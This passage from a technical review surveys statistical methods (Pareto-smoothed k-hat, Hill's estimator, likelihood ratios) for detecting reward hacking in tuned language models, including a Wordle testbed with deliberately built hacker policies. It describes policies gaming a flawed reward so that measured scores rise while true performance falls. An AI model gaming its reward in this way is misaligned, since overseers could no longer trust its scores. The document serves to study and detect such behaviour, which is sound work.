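However, a token-level measure can detect a hack that the length of the text would otherwise hide. Suppose one of 10,000 base answers, each 1,000 tokens long, contains the hack. If the factor of 5,000 comes from a single token, the token-level ESS drops from 99% to 29%. If it is spread over 20 tokens, each has a ratio of only about 1.5, and the ESS barely changes. The tail of the token ratios therefore shows whether tuning drastically changed the probability of any single token, but not whether any whole text became much more likely.

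### Length-normalised ratios

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) takes the T-th root of the whole-text ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The log-ratio is then the average of the token log-ratios rather than their sum, and its standard deviation shrinks to σ/√T. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the typical deviation from 1 is about 0.3%. This is why the limits on the ratio are so narrow. In their experiments, Lei and colleagues allowed GSPO's ratio to differ from 1 by 0.002, while GRPO's could go 0.2 below 1 or 0.28 above it.

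Taking the root discards the total change. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that two answers with the same token statistics but different lengths get the same weight, even though their true ratios differ. If the average log-ratio per token is 0.01, the true ratio is 2.7 for 100 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000, but GSPO's ratio is 1.01 for both.

Taking the root doesn't change how texts of the same length rank, but it does change the shape of the tail. At s = 0.003, the formula above gives a local shape of −0.17, almost exactly that of a normal distribution, and the value is nearly the same for 100 tokens as for 10,000. A low k-hat for length-normalised ratios therefore isn't evidence that the whole-text ratio has a light tail. The normalised ratio also isn't an importance weight, because its average over texts from the older policy isn't 1.

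### Prefix ratios

The prefix ratio at token t is the product of the token ratios up to and including t. Zhang et al. and Lei et al. both derive it as the exact correction for that token's contribution to an update. It leaves out the ratios of later tokens, which add variance but no relevant information. If each token has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 and the ratios are independent, the prefix ratio at token 100 has a variance of 1.7, while the full ratio for a 1,000-token answer has a variance of about 21,000.

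In the derivation, the correction is exact when a token's advantage, which measures how much better the token is than average, doesn't depend on later tokens. In their training runs, both groups give every token the score of the finished answer, which does depend on later tokens, so the correction isn't exact there.

Experiments give conflicting results on how well prefix ratios work. Zhang and colleagues limited the log of the prefix ratio to a range that widens like √t, and averaged 51.4% on four mathematics competitions with Qwen3-4B, against 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. Lei and colleagues averaged 52.7% on seven benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base when they used the plain product, the worst of four ways to summarise the prefix. Their own method, which multiplies the smallest earlier token ratio by the current one, reached 58.3%, and a geometric mean reached 57.3%. They used much older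 answers than Zhang and colleagues did, and a fixed cap of 5, which the ratio for a long prefix can easily exceed. When Zhang and colleagues tried a fixed range, it affected almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones, and replacing it with the widening range raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average from 55.7% to 58.8%. The difference between the two studies may therefore come from the cap or from the age of the answers, and neither study shows which.

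The prefix ratio and the smallest-ratio method are very different as ways to measure a tail. At the last token, the prefix ratio equals w, so it depends on length in the same way. How it changes through the text is also useful, because a sudden jump indicates a decisive token and a steady rise indicates a change spread over many tokens. The smallest-ratio method is designed to reduce the influence of answers that the new policy has become unlikely to write. It records where probability fell, so it gives little information about the texts whose probability rose most.

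### Clipping, damping and prescribed tails

Clipping limits how much a ratio can affect an update, but it doesn't necessarily limit the ratio itself. Cho and Xu measured k-hat for the raw ratios during ordinary PPO training of six simulated robots and found values from 0.47 to 1.00. A generalized Pareto curve fitted worst where k-hat was highest, with a correlation of 0.82 between observed and fitted quantiles, compared with 0.98 where k-hat was lowest.

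These ratios are for single actions, not texts, but they may show a similar effect of dimension. An action sets all of a robot's motors at once, so its ratio is also a product. The three robots with at most six motors had k-hats of about 0.5, and the three with eight or seventeen had 0.67, 0.96 and 1.00. Six robots are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

Some methods cap the weight itself. Others damp it smoothly, as Shen and colleagues do in their method VESPO. They keep the whole-text ratio, without taking a root, but for better-than-average answers they replace it with

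w² · exp(3(1 − w)).

VESPO's damped weight equals 1 at w = 1, 0.20 at w = 2 and 0.00015 at w = 5. It never exceeds about 1.2, so its tail holds no information about large ratios. However, the trainer must compute w before damping it, and could record it then. When each batch supplied eight updates, VESPO averaged 70.0% on mathematics benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 59.1% for the best alternative. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it only tied the best alternative. Lei and colleagues later tested VESPO with answers that were several batches old, and it scored 55.1%, compared with 58.3% for their own method.

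Cho and Xu's Ordered Policy Optimization (OPO) uses the generalized Pareto distribution as a target rather than a diagnostic. In each batch, it sorts the ratios of the better-than-average actions and selects the largest ones by the same rule as Pareto smoothing. It then assigns each selected ratio a target from a Pareto curve with k = 0.33 and uses a quadratic penalty to move the ratio towards that target. For worse-than-average actions, it does the same with the inverse ratios.

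For example, 400 better-than-average actions give a tail of 60. If the threshold is 1.2, the target is about 1.28 for the middle of the tail and 2.37 for the largest ratio. PPO would stop rewarding all 60 at the same limit. In the experiments, the measured k-hat broadly followed the prescribed values of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.70, and 0.33 generally gave the best results. OPO performed well against established methods on simulated robots and Atari games, but Cho and Xu did not test it on language models.

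If someone trained a language model this way, the k-hat of each update would mostly reflect the designer's choice of k. It would be a poor test for reward hacking, because the training would have shaped the tail that k-hat measures. And because many small changes multiply, a moderate tail at every update wouldn't guarantee a moderate tail relative to the base model.

### Reweighting a reward model's training data

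One use of these ratios does compare a tuned model with its starting point. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study a reward model trained on pairs of answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. As training moves the policy away from those answers, the reward model becomes less accurate on what the policy now writes, so they retrain it on the original pairs, weighting each pair by the product of the ratios w for the preferred and rejected answers. This requires no new answers or human labels.

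A product of two whole-text ratios varies even more than a single ratio. If the two log-ratios are independent, the spread of their sum is √2 times as large, the same as for a single text twice as long. To control this, Ackermann and colleagues first replace the original distribution in the denominator with a mixture that is 90% original and 10% new, which limits the weight to 10. They also raise the weights to the power 0.001. Since 10 to the power 0.001 is 1.002, all pairs count almost equally. Even without the mixture, a pair with a weight of a million would count only 1.4% more than a pair with a weight of 1.

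The full method nevertheless improved the results. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the tuned model's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting. It is less clear how much the ratios contributed, because the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each round. In a separate comparison with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6% after one round and 71.7% after two. Larger powers, up to 0.03, also beat PPO but showed no consistent trend. These results support the training procedure as a whole, but they are weak evidence that whole-text ratios can give a reward model useful information, because the method removes nearly all the differences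 between the ratios.

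## Which estimators to trust, and how to take the measurement

Training methods mostly avoid the whole-text ratio w, but its tail is still the one that matters when comparing a tuned model with its base. Besides the k-hat of Pareto smoothing, statisticians have several ways to estimate the tail shape k, and language model researchers already use some of them. For example, Hsu and colleagues applied Hill's estimator to reward scores, one prompt at a time. The choice of estimator matters less than errors in the ratios and differences in text length.

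### Four estimators

All four estimators use the M largest ratios in a sample and a threshold u, the largest ratio outside that group.

Hill's estimator (1975) is the average of log(w/u) over the M largest ratios, where u is the threshold. Drees, de Haan and Resnick note in *How to Make a Hill Plot* (2000) that it is the maximum likelihood estimate when the data follow an exact power law. An analyst can compute it from the log-ratios without taking exponentials, which helps when the log-ratios are in the hundreds. But log(w/u) is never negative for these ratios, so the estimate can't be negative either, even when the ratios have an upper limit and the true k is below zero.

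Pickands' estimator, also from 1975, uses only three of the ratios. Let a, b and c be the ratios that rank M/4, M/2 and M from the top. The estimate is

log₂((a − b) / (b − c)).

In a power-law tail, halving the rank multiplies the gap between successive ratios by 2^k, and the formula recovers k from that factor. The estimate can be negative, but it is noisy because the formula uses almost none of the data.

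Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan proposed the moment estimator in 1989. As *A simple estimator for the M-index of functions in M* (2015) gives it, the formula amounts to

H + 1 − ½ / (1 − H²/Q),

where H is Hill's estimate and Q is the average of the squares of the same logarithms. For an exact power law, Q is 2H² and the terms after H cancel. If the logarithms vary less than that, the correction is negative.

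The generalized Pareto fit, which gives k-hat, estimates the scale σ along with k. Hill's estimator is the same fit with σ fixed at k·u. An analyst can fit the curve by maximum likelihood or by the Zhang–Stephens method. Vehtari and colleagues chose the Zhang–Stephens method for its lower bias and higher efficiency. Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Efficient likelihood-based inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, report that the Zhang–Stephens method has considerable bias for some shapes even in large samples. Their k has the opposite sign, so the problem affects very short tails, with k below about −0.5 in the notation used here, and not heavy ones.

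The next table compares the four estimators on 10,000 base texts, using the top 3%. The standard errors come from large-sample formulas and the other values come directly from the distributions; none were simulated. The log-normal columns assume a per-token standard deviation of 0.1 in the log-ratio, as before.

| Estimator | Standard error when k = 0.7 | Log-normal, 100 tokens | Log-normal, 1,000 tokens | Log-normal, 4,000 tokens | Best-of-100 |
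|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Moment | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Generalized Pareto (k-hat) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| Pickands | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| True k | | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the likelihood ratio is log-normal and its log has standard deviation s, Hill's estimate at the top 3% is about 0.39s, and the moment estimate is about 0.39s − 0.12. Both therefore grow with the square root of the text length, as k-hat does. Switching estimators doesn't solve the problem of long texts, because all four estimators describe the same part of the tail, which really is steep.

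The estimators differ much more on best-of-100, where no ratio can exceed 100. Hill's estimate is 1.5, higher than its estimate for the 1,000-token log-normal, and only the generalized Pareto fit gives a negative value. The generalized Pareto fit is also less noisy than Pickands' estimator, so it is the best choice for the main figure. Hill's estimator is the most precise when the tail is an exact power law, and is a useful second figure. A large gap between the two suggests that the tail isn't a power law above u.

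### Choosing the threshold

The choice of M strongly affects Hill's estimate. Drees and colleagues show that an ordinary Hill plot works well only when the data are close to an exact power law. They recommend also plotting the estimates with M on a logarithmic scale, which gives more room to those based on only the very largest values. In one of their examples, with 5,000 draws and a true k of 5, the logarithmic plot is far more informative than the ordinary one.

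A steady decline in Hill's estimate as the tail fraction shrinks is a reason to doubt a power law. For the log-normal with 1,000-token texts, the estimate falls from 1.5 at the top 10% to 1.2 at the top 3%, 1.1 at the top 1% and 0.9 at the top 0.1%. With 10,000 texts, the standard error is about 0.05 at the top 10% and 0.1 at the top 1%, so the plot would show the decline between them. At the top 0.1%, only ten texts remain and the standard error is about 0.3.

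A straight line on a logarithmic plot is much weaker evidence. *Power Law Tails in Log Normal Data* (Maclachlan, 2011) draws 1,000 log-normal values and regresses log size on log rank for the top percentiles. The line often explains more than 98% of the variance, although the data have no power-law tail.

A plot also gives an analyst many estimates to choose from. Vehtari and colleagues tested several methods that pick the threshold from the data and found that k-hat varied more with these methods than with the fixed rule for M. It is safer to take the main estimate from the fixed rule and use the plot only as a check.

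### A test on toxicity scores

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence on how tail estimates behave in language-model evaluation. Zhou measured toxicity scores rather than probability ratios but fitted the same generalized Pareto distribution, and most of the errors found could also occur with ratios.

Zhou asked whether tail shape could distinguish two models that have the same average toxicity and the same average among their worst tenth of answers. Four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each completed 30,000 prompts from a standard toxicity benchmark, and a classifier called Detoxify gave each completion a score between 0 and 1. Before these runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, or gates, for a valid comparison:

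| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference in means lies within ±0.10 on the log-odds scale |
| Equal tail size | The same for the average of the worst tenth, within ±0.20 |
| Sample size | At least 500 scores above the threshold for each model by default, and about 1,570 to detect a difference of 0.10 in k |
| Fit | An Anderson–Darling test, which compares the data with the fitted curve, doesn't reject the generalized Pareto distribution |
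| Stability | The estimate of k changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points either way |

A pair that met all five also needed 95% intervals for k that didn't overlap, and estimates more than 0.10 apart.

The sample-size requirement comes from the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate. To detect a difference Δ between two tail shapes near k, with 80% power at the 5% level, each model needs

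n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 + k)² / Δ²

scores above the threshold. For k = 0 and Δ = 0.10 this gives about 1,570, or 31,400 texts per model if the threshold is the top 5%.

The formula requires more ratios above the threshold when the tail is heavy, about 4,500 at k = 0.7. Pareto smoothing uses only the 3√S largest of S ratios, so each model would need about 2.3 million texts. With 10,000 texts per model, the smallest difference in k that an analyst could reliably detect is about 0.39 by the same formula, so k-hat values of 0.8 and 0.6 for two tuned models are little evidence that their tails differ.

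Zhou describes the formula as a necessary minimum. In simulations with 1,500 values above the threshold, a true difference of 0.15 met the two final criteria in 90% of trials. A true difference of 0.10 met them in at most about 46%, because about half of the estimated differences fell below the required 0.10.

### Three false positives

A small pilot produced the first false result. Zhou added random noise to one model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens, and scored 2,000 completions with and without the noise. The estimate of k rose by 0.28, from 0.69 to 0.97, and the result passed the Anderson–Darling test. But only 100 scores lay above each threshold, so the difference had a standard error of about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

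Those estimates near 0.9 were suspect. At the top 5%, the estimates for all four models were between 0.91 and 1.21, but the generalized Pareto distribution fitted only one of them acceptably. At the top 1%, the estimate for Mistral-Nemo was −1.01, because many of its highest scores were clustered just below 1. Zhou attributes the apparent heavy tails to the upper limit on the scores. After each score p was converted to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the estimates at the top 1% were between −0.18 and 0, and all four fits were acceptable.

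Converting to log-odds removes the limit at 1, but for small probabilities it is also almost the same as taking a logarithm. Taking a logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, so some of the drop in k would have occurred without any limit at 1. The equivalent step for a probability ratio w would be to estimate the tail of log w, but the importance weights are w, and their moments depend on the tail of w.

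The third false result depended on the threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their intervals didn't overlap. The pair met every requirement except stability. Across a wider scan of thresholds, Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.17. Reporting only the top 3% would have hidden the fact that the neighbouring thresholds didn't support the difference.

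No pair met all the requirements at any threshold. At the top 1%, only the same two models were similar enough in mean and tail size to compare. Their estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required minimum, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes that tail shape added no useful information here, but does not rule out a difference. The result depends on one pair, and Zhou switched to log-odds and to the top 1% after seeing the data. No claim has yet passed the protocol on real data, so we don't know how well it would confirm a true one.

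Zhou also scored the same completions by their average negative log-probability per token under a single judge model, which is closer to a probability ratio than the first scoring method. These scores have no upper limit, yet the generalized Pareto distribution failed the test for every model at every threshold tried. The highest scores came from program code, boilerplate and stray formatting markers rather than from more extreme versions of ordinary text. The tail of w may well contain a similar mixture, in which case a single k would describe none of its parts.

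### Errors in the ratios

Even a good estimator gives wrong results if the ratios are wrong, and small errors per token add up over a long text. The same model can give a text different probabilities when it is run in different programs, and reinforcement learning systems often generate texts with one program and compute probabilities for training with another. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared two such programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, using identical model weights. For three models, the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities ranged from 0.00038 to 0.00074 nats per token.

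If these errors are roughly normal and independent between tokens, the log-ratio of a text with T tokens has a standard deviation of √(2 · KL · T), where KL is the value per token. At 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 0.9 to 1.2, and a sample of 10,000 texts would give a k-hat of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 2.7 to 3.9, and k-hat would be roughly 0.9 to 1.3. An analyst comparing a model with itself could therefore find what looks like a very heavy tail.

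Ke and colleagues trace the discrepancy to differences in how precisely the programs store and round numbers, which low-level routines they use, and the order in which they add numbers. Number formats have a large effect. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of magnitudes but keeps few significant digits. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, recommend the older FP16 format, which is eight times as precise within a narrower range. *Relax* (2026) reports that switching to FP16 in tests on Qwen3-4B reduced the absolute difference in log-probability between the two programs from 0.0122 to 0.0016.

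For a tail measurement, the simplest precaution is to score both models with the same program, at the highest precision available. Combining log-probabilities saved during generation for the base model with recomputed ones for the tuned model would put the whole discrepancy between the two programs into w. Some error remains even with a single program, because models with different weights make different rounding errors. Ke and colleagues also found that raising the precision of only some parts of the calculation could make the mismatch slightly worse.

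Sampling settings can distort the measurement more severely. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely, or with a top-p cut-off, which removes the least likely tokens at each step. The texts then don't come from the distribution whose probabilities appear in w. If a cut-off removes 1% of the probability at each token, only about one in 23,000 unrestricted texts of 1,000 tokens would pass it at every step, so the sample represents a tiny part of what the base model can write. The sample would also miss any hack that begins with an unlikely token. Qi and colleagues avoided this by generating new answers at temperature 1 without top-p before comparing probabilities.

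Prompt formats and tokenisation can cause similar errors. A chat template adds markers around the user's message, so if the two models receive different templates, w compares the probabilities of an answer under two different prompts. If their tokenisers split the same text differently, the tokens can't be paired to compute token ratios. Even with one tokeniser, converting an answer to plain text and back can change its tokens, so the analyst should save the token sequence the model generated.

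If a length limit stops an answer at 2,000 tokens, the ratio for those tokens is correct for the event that an answer begins that way, but it leaves out anything the model would have written later. Discarding unfinished answers is worse because it makes the sample unrepresentative, especially if tuning has made answers longer.

Ratios saved during training may already have had their largest values capped or removed. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes the options in verl, a widely used training library. One option caps whole-text ratios, typically at a value between 2 and 10, and another discards texts whose ratios fall outside a set range. Li notes that whole-text ratios become more extreme with length, so a fixed limit mostly removes long answers. A k-hat computed after such a step would reflect the chosen limit rather than the tail of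 the model's original ratios.

Pooling can also mislead when every ratio is correct. Hill's estimate at the top 3% is 0.39 for the 100-token log-normal texts in the table above and 1.2 for the 1,000-token ones. Pooling equal numbers of the two gives 0.70, which describes neither group. Pooling across prompts can mislead in the same way if tuning changed the model's answers to some prompts much more than to others.

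### A procedure

The following steps guard against most of these errors.

1. State which model generates the texts and which way up the ratio is. Sample at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. If possible, draw 10,000 texts from each model, because comparing the two values of k-hat helps to separate a power law from a log-normal.
2. Score every text under both models with the same program, prompt template and token sequence, including the end marker of finished texts. Save the log-ratio of each token.
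3. Run a control. Score the base model's texts a second time with the base model, using the other program or a different batch size, and compute k-hat from the differences. If the control's log-ratios vary nearly as much as the real ones, the measurement is mostly numerical noise.
4. Check that w averages about 1 over all the base texts, then group the texts by prompt, or by type of prompt, and by length. The average within a length group needn't be 1, because tuning may have made that length more or less common. This doesn't affect k-hat, which ignores constant factors.
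5. Compute k-hat for each group with the fixed rule for M. Then plot it against the threshold from the top 10% to the top 1%, with Hill's estimate alongside.
6. Give an interval for each estimate. If a group contains several prompts, resample whole prompts with replacement and repeat the calculation, because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar ratios.
7. Compare k-hat with the value that a log-normal with the same mean and variance in the log-ratio would give.

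Small groups need a stricter limit on k-hat if the analyst also wants a weighted estimate. Vehtari's *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a guide to functions in the R package posterior, gives a limit of 0.62 for 400 draws. The package calculates k-hat, the limit and the minimum sample size.

When estimating the average of some quantity f, the tail of f · w may matter as well as the tail of w. Vehtari and colleagues therefore recommend also computing k-hat for f · w, or for √(1 + f²) · w if f can be zero. When f only records whether an answer contains a hack, √(1 + f²) is at most 1.41, so k-hat will usually be about the same as for w. If f is a reward without an upper limit, the products can have a much heavier tail than w.

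### The length-matched comparison

The last step in the list is a proposal based on the log-normal calculations above, not established practice. It is meant to show how much of k-hat comes from the ordinary spread of log-ratios in long texts and how much comes from something more unusual.

The analyst first computes the mean and standard deviation of the log-ratios in a group, then draws the same number of values from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, exponentiates them, and computes k-hat with the same software. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gives the range of k-hat values to expect if the ratios were log-normal. The gap between the observed k-hat and the middle of that range is the useful figure.

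These are approximate results for four hypothetical samples of 10,000 base texts:

| Sample | Standard deviation of the log-ratio | k-hat | k-hat of the matching log-normal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token texts, no hack | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Exact power law with k = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary answers with little variation, and one hack with w = 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
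| 1,000-token texts, and one hack with w = 34 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The usual cut-offs would label the first sample very bad and the third good, although only the third contains a hack. The comparison reverses these labels. When k-hat is near zero and the tail has 300 ratios, its standard error is about 0.06, so a gap of 0.4 is far too large to be chance. The comparison fails on the fourth sample. As in the earlier example with this hack, the ratios of ordinary answers average 0.5 rather than 1, but about 18 of the 10,000 still exceed the hack's. No method based only on whole-text ratios could find the hack there, though a check of the token ratios might.

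A gap can also arise without any hack, because log-ratios won't be normal in a group that still mixes code with prose, or short texts with long ones. So the first response to a large gap should be to divide the group further and see whether the gap persists.

The opposite error can also occur, because the variance of the log-ratio depends on very small ratios as well as very large ones. If tuning made some answers almost impossible, their hugely negative log-ratios widen the matching log-normal and can hide a heavy upper tail. In the extreme case of best-of-100, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 99, so the matching log-normal would have a k-hat above 30, while the observed value is about −0.1. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with a standard deviation estimated from only the upper half of the data. Dividing the distance from the median to the 90th percentile by 1.28 gives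 such an estimate, which matches the usual formula when the distribution is normal. If the two standard deviations differ widely, the log-normal is a poor match for the ratios and the gap in k-hat is hard to interpret.

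## An experiment comparing hacked and benign policies

No published study appears to report k-hat, or any other tail estimate, for tuned-to-base ratios in models known to hack their reward and in models known not to, so there is no direct evidence on whether a heavy tail in w accompanies reward hacking. Of the two closest studies, one gives tail estimates for whole answers, but from models not trained to hack. The other compares hacked and benign versions of a small Wordle-playing model but gives no tail estimates.

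Related work has studied the tails of other distributions. Cho and Xu set a target shape for the tail of the ratios between successive policies, in simulated robots and Atari games. Kwa et al. and Zhang et al. studied the tails of rewards.

### Tail estimates for whole answers

Landesberg (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried to predict the quality of four models' answers using 4,961 answers that Llama 3.3 70B had already written. This required the ratio of each model's probability to Llama's for every logged answer. The study reports Hill's tail index for these ratios, which is 1/k:

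| Compared model | k | ESS | Logged answers typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone (same model and prompt) | 0.93 | 26% | 80% |
| Same model, different prompt | 1.8 | 0.6% | 49% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.1 | 0.7% | 19% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 7.7 | 0.4% | 26% |

A cheap automatic judge scored the unhelpful answers 0.31 higher than GPT-5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1, but showed no significant bias on the other three models. The model that gave the unhelpful answers also has the heaviest tail, which is consistent with heavy tails being a sign of hacking. But the larger model has a k of 3.1 without an inflated score, and even fewer of the logged answers are typical of it.

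The clone's result casts doubt on all four estimates of k. The clone's true ratio is 1 for every answer, so its ratios have no tail, yet its estimated k is 0.93. Landesberg suspects errors in the recorded probabilities, caused by, for example, mismatched tokenisation or inconsistent results from the model provider. The control run described in the previous section is designed to catch such errors. The other three estimates are above 1, but the true k can't be above 1 for texts sampled from the logging model. The larger model's ratios span about 130 powers of ten, and a log-normal distribution that wide would also give a Hill estimate far above 1.

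### Distance or hacking

There is a reason to expect hacks to have large ratios. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar idea to detect hacking. Its detector measures what share of a tuned model's answers are outliers relative to the starting model's answers in the reward model's internal representation, and treats a larger share as more severe hacking.

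Another possible explanation is that these measures detect how much the fine-tuned model differs from the base model, whatever the cause. A genuine improvement can also change a model substantially, and a hacked answer need not have a larger likelihood ratio than a correct one.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared hacks with correct answers in a setting small enough that they could compute every probability. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At the KL-penalised optimum, both accepted answers to a problem would have the same ratio, because they earn the same reward. After training, however, the wrong answer's log-ratio was on average 9.0 nats below the right answer's (a factor of about 8,000) when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and 3.7 nats below (a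 factor of about 40) when the same wrong answer worked on all 64.

The pattern depends on the training settings. At a higher learning rate, the wrong answer that was rewarded on every problem rose from about 13% of rewarded answers to about 73%, so the hack gained more than the correct answers did. Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the problems sharing parameters. Rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too, and accepting it makes it more likely.

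Staying close to known behaviour does not guarantee safety either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that conservative offline training, which is meant to keep a model close to its data, amplified reward hacking during later online training. *IR³* (2026) examines what changed between the two models rather than how much. Its method reconstructs a reward that would explain the difference, splits that reward into interpretable features, and identifies the features most responsible for known hacked behaviours.

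### The Wordle set-up

Roussel (2026) tested the two explanations against each other in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The aim was to find out whether records of an old policy's games can show that a new policy is hacking its reward or only that it has changed.

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, each letter is marked green if it is in the right place, yellow if it is in the word but in a different place, and grey if it isn't in the word. Roussel used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and limited the game to 156 words, which made it possible to compute the exact probability of every guess and therefore the exact likelihood ratio for a whole game.

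All the policies derive from one model, which Roussel made by fine-tuning Qwen to imitate a scripted solver. Policy A was trained from that model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving games. It then played 2,000 logged games, in which each of its choices had a 15% chance of being replaced by a word picked at random from 156. Every word's probability of being played was therefore at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001, which Roussel calls the exploration floor.

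The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. To count as a plausible mistake, it had to correlate at least 0.30 with a truth score that favours faster solutions, and policy A had to score at least 1.5 times as much as a random player under it. It met both conditions, with a correlation of 0.67 and a ratio of 1.72, while a reward for yellow tiles alone met neither (−0.16 and 0.79).

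Roussel certified a policy as hacked if its flawed reward was higher than the ancestor's and its truth score was lower. In the final version of this test, every policy played 200 games with the same secret words.

### Seven training runs without a hack

Roussel first tried to produce hacking by training with GRPO on three flawed rewards, but failed seven times. Several runs instead made the model a better player, with two raising the solve rate from 0.575 to 0.665 and 0.680. The model had little to gain from cheating, because exploiting a reward averaged over guesses yielded only about 0.03 to 0.04 more than normal play.

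Summing the reward over guesses allowed longer games to score higher. With the yellow-heavy reward, collecting yellow tiles could earn 3.2 to 3.4 per game, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 for a fast solution. The sixth run used this reward, and the exploit briefly appeared. Average game length reached the maximum of six guesses around the 80th of 100 training groups but fell back to 3.75 by the end, and the final policy scored no higher on the flawed reward than the ancestor. The seventh run removed the KL penalty and still produced no hack. A checkpoint from the middle of the sixth run might have been certified as a hacker, but Roussel reports the certification test only for the final policy.

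EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning didn't elicit hacking there either, and the researchers turned to fine-tuning on exploits.

### Policies made by imitation

Roussel then wrote a teacher program that chose guesses for their expected yellow-heavy reward and tended to avoid possible answers. Fine-tuning the ancestor on 16,000 of the teacher's moves produced a strong hacker that solved only 12.5% of its games. A lighter version, trained on 4,000 moves, solved 24%.

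A third hacker looked like an improvement on the ancestor when judged by solve rate alone. Its teacher collected yellow tiles for the first four or five guesses and then tried to solve the game. The resulting policy raised the flawed reward from 0.390 to 0.527 and the solve rate from 0.530 to 0.645, but its truth score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The evidence that this late-solving policy is a hacker is weaker than for the other two. An earlier version, whose teacher switched to solving after four guesses, passed certification with a fall of 0.051 in the truth score. Two repeats with a less noisy test gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and Roussel withdrew the claim that it was a hacker. The late-solving policy's fall of 0.038 was measured with the less noisy test, but it is smaller than the 0.051 that failed to replicate. The policy did worse than the ancestor on 35% of the secret words and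 better on about 36%.

The comparison also needed policies that weren't hackers. The benign drift policy was trained on the same reward as A, with slightly different settings. The benign improver was trained further to imitate the scripted solver, which roughly doubled its truth score to 0.527. The degraded policy was made by fine-tuning the ancestor on its own games with the highest total flawed reward, which lowered both scores.

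### Effective sample size and the largest weight

The table gives the effective sample size (ESS) as a fraction of the 2,000 logged games. Score changes are relative to the ancestor, and the last column gives the share of a policy's guesses to which A assigns only about the floor probability.

| Policy | Flawed reward | Truth score | ESS | Largest weight | Share at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
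| Benign drift | same | same | 0.64 | 7.3 | 0.05 |
| Sixth training run | same | slightly lower | 0.48 | 28.9 | 0.02 |
| Degraded | lower | lower | 0.12 | 41.9 | 0.12 |
| Benign improver | higher | higher | 0.03 | 168.7 | 0.01 |
| Withdrawn hacker | higher | same | 0.00 | 15.3 | 0.12 |
| Late-solving hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 63.9 | 0.15 |
| Strong hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 223.1 | 0.15 |
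| Light hacker | higher | lower | 0.00 | 2,041.1 | 0.16 |

Before the comparison, Roussel decided to trust a weighted estimate only if its ESS was at least 0.05. For the three policies above that limit, the weighted estimate of the flawed reward was within about 0.014 of the value from actual play.

All three certified hackers had an ESS that rounds to zero, but the 0.05 limit doesn't separate hackers from other policies, because the benign improver also fell below it. The degraded policy stayed above it. A limit of 0.01, chosen after seeing the results, would separate the certified hackers from the benign policies, but Roussel leaves open whether another round of honest imitation would push the improver below that too.

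A limit of 0.01 would also flag the withdrawn hacker. Whether this would be a false alarm depends on the definition of hacking. It would be one under Roussel's test, which requires the truth score to fall, because here the score stayed flat. But under the definition in *EvalSafetyGap*, the policy could count as a hacker, because it raised the measured reward by exploiting a flaw rather than by achieving the intended outcome.

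The largest weight is a worse guide than ESS. It is higher for the benign improver than for the late-solving hacker, and lower for the withdrawn hacker than for any other policy except the benign drift. A low value can mean that the logs contain hardly any games like the new policy's.

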